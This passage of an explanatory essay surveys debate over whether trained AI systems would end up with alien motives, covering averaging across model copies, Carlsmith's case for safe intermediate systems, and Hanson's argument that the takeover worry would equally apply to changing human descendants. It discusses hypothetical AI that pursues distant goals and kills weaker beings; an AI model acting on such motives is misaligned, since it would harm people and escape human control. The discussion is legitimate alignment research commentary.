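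Averaging across many systems shrinks their random pulls only if those pulls are independent. Suppose each system has a pull of 0.1 towards human welfare and a random pull of typical size 1 in some other direction. In one system, the random pull is ten times as strong as the useful one. Averaged over 10,000 independent systems, the random pull shrinks to 1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01, a tenth of the useful one. If the 10,000 systems are copies of one model, however, they all have the same random pull, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The ways human drives depart from fitness don't seem to be independent either. Birth rates have fallen in nearly every country within a few generations, which suggests that people share whatever makes them want small families under modern conditions.

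The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) approaches the problem differently in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives would be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, and that even minor flaws might matter in such a system. But he argues that nobody needs to build one. He thinks an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe. This lowers the standard that training has to meet, but the standard would rise again if companies built systems to pursue distant goals on their own, which they would have commercial reasons to do.

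### Descendants who change

Robin Hanson thinks that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if it worked, would also apply to our descendants. He reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). As he summarises it, we can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing how selection or training shaped it, and very few of the things it might want leave room for joy or for weaker creatures. Natural selection and culture will go on shaping our descendants, so by the same reasoning they too will want unpredictable things, feel little happiness, and kill anyone less powerful than themselves. To be consistent, we would have to stop our descendants from changing at all.

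Some people told Hanson that AI differs from our descendants because it could change much faster. He answers that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care about calendar years rather than how much creatures live through. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook this because they consider culture minor compared with DNA. Hanson expects joy to be common among minds. He also doubts that people can influence an AI only early on, because there may be a long period in which they respond to what AI systems do and reward some behaviour over others.

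A commenter under the review replies that someone can believe most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine without believing that every change to an engine's design will break it. A knowledgeable engineer can improve a design that random changes would ruin. In the same way, beings who value joy can deliberately create others who value it, and the danger comes from leaving the outcome to chance.

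This works for descendants whom people shape on purpose, but most changes in human values have not been deliberate. Nobody planned the shift from six children to two, or the spread of the idea that lending at interest is respectable. People have probably stayed recognisable through centuries of such drift because every child starts with nearly the same inborn drives as its great-grandparents. Anyone who trusts our descendants for this reason is relying on Sotala's claim that evolved drives are robust, and can still fear AI, because a neural network does not start with those drives. If future people could rewrite their own drives, this reason for trust would weaken. Their values would depend on choices and accidents much as an AI's do, and Hanson's comparison would be much harder to answer.
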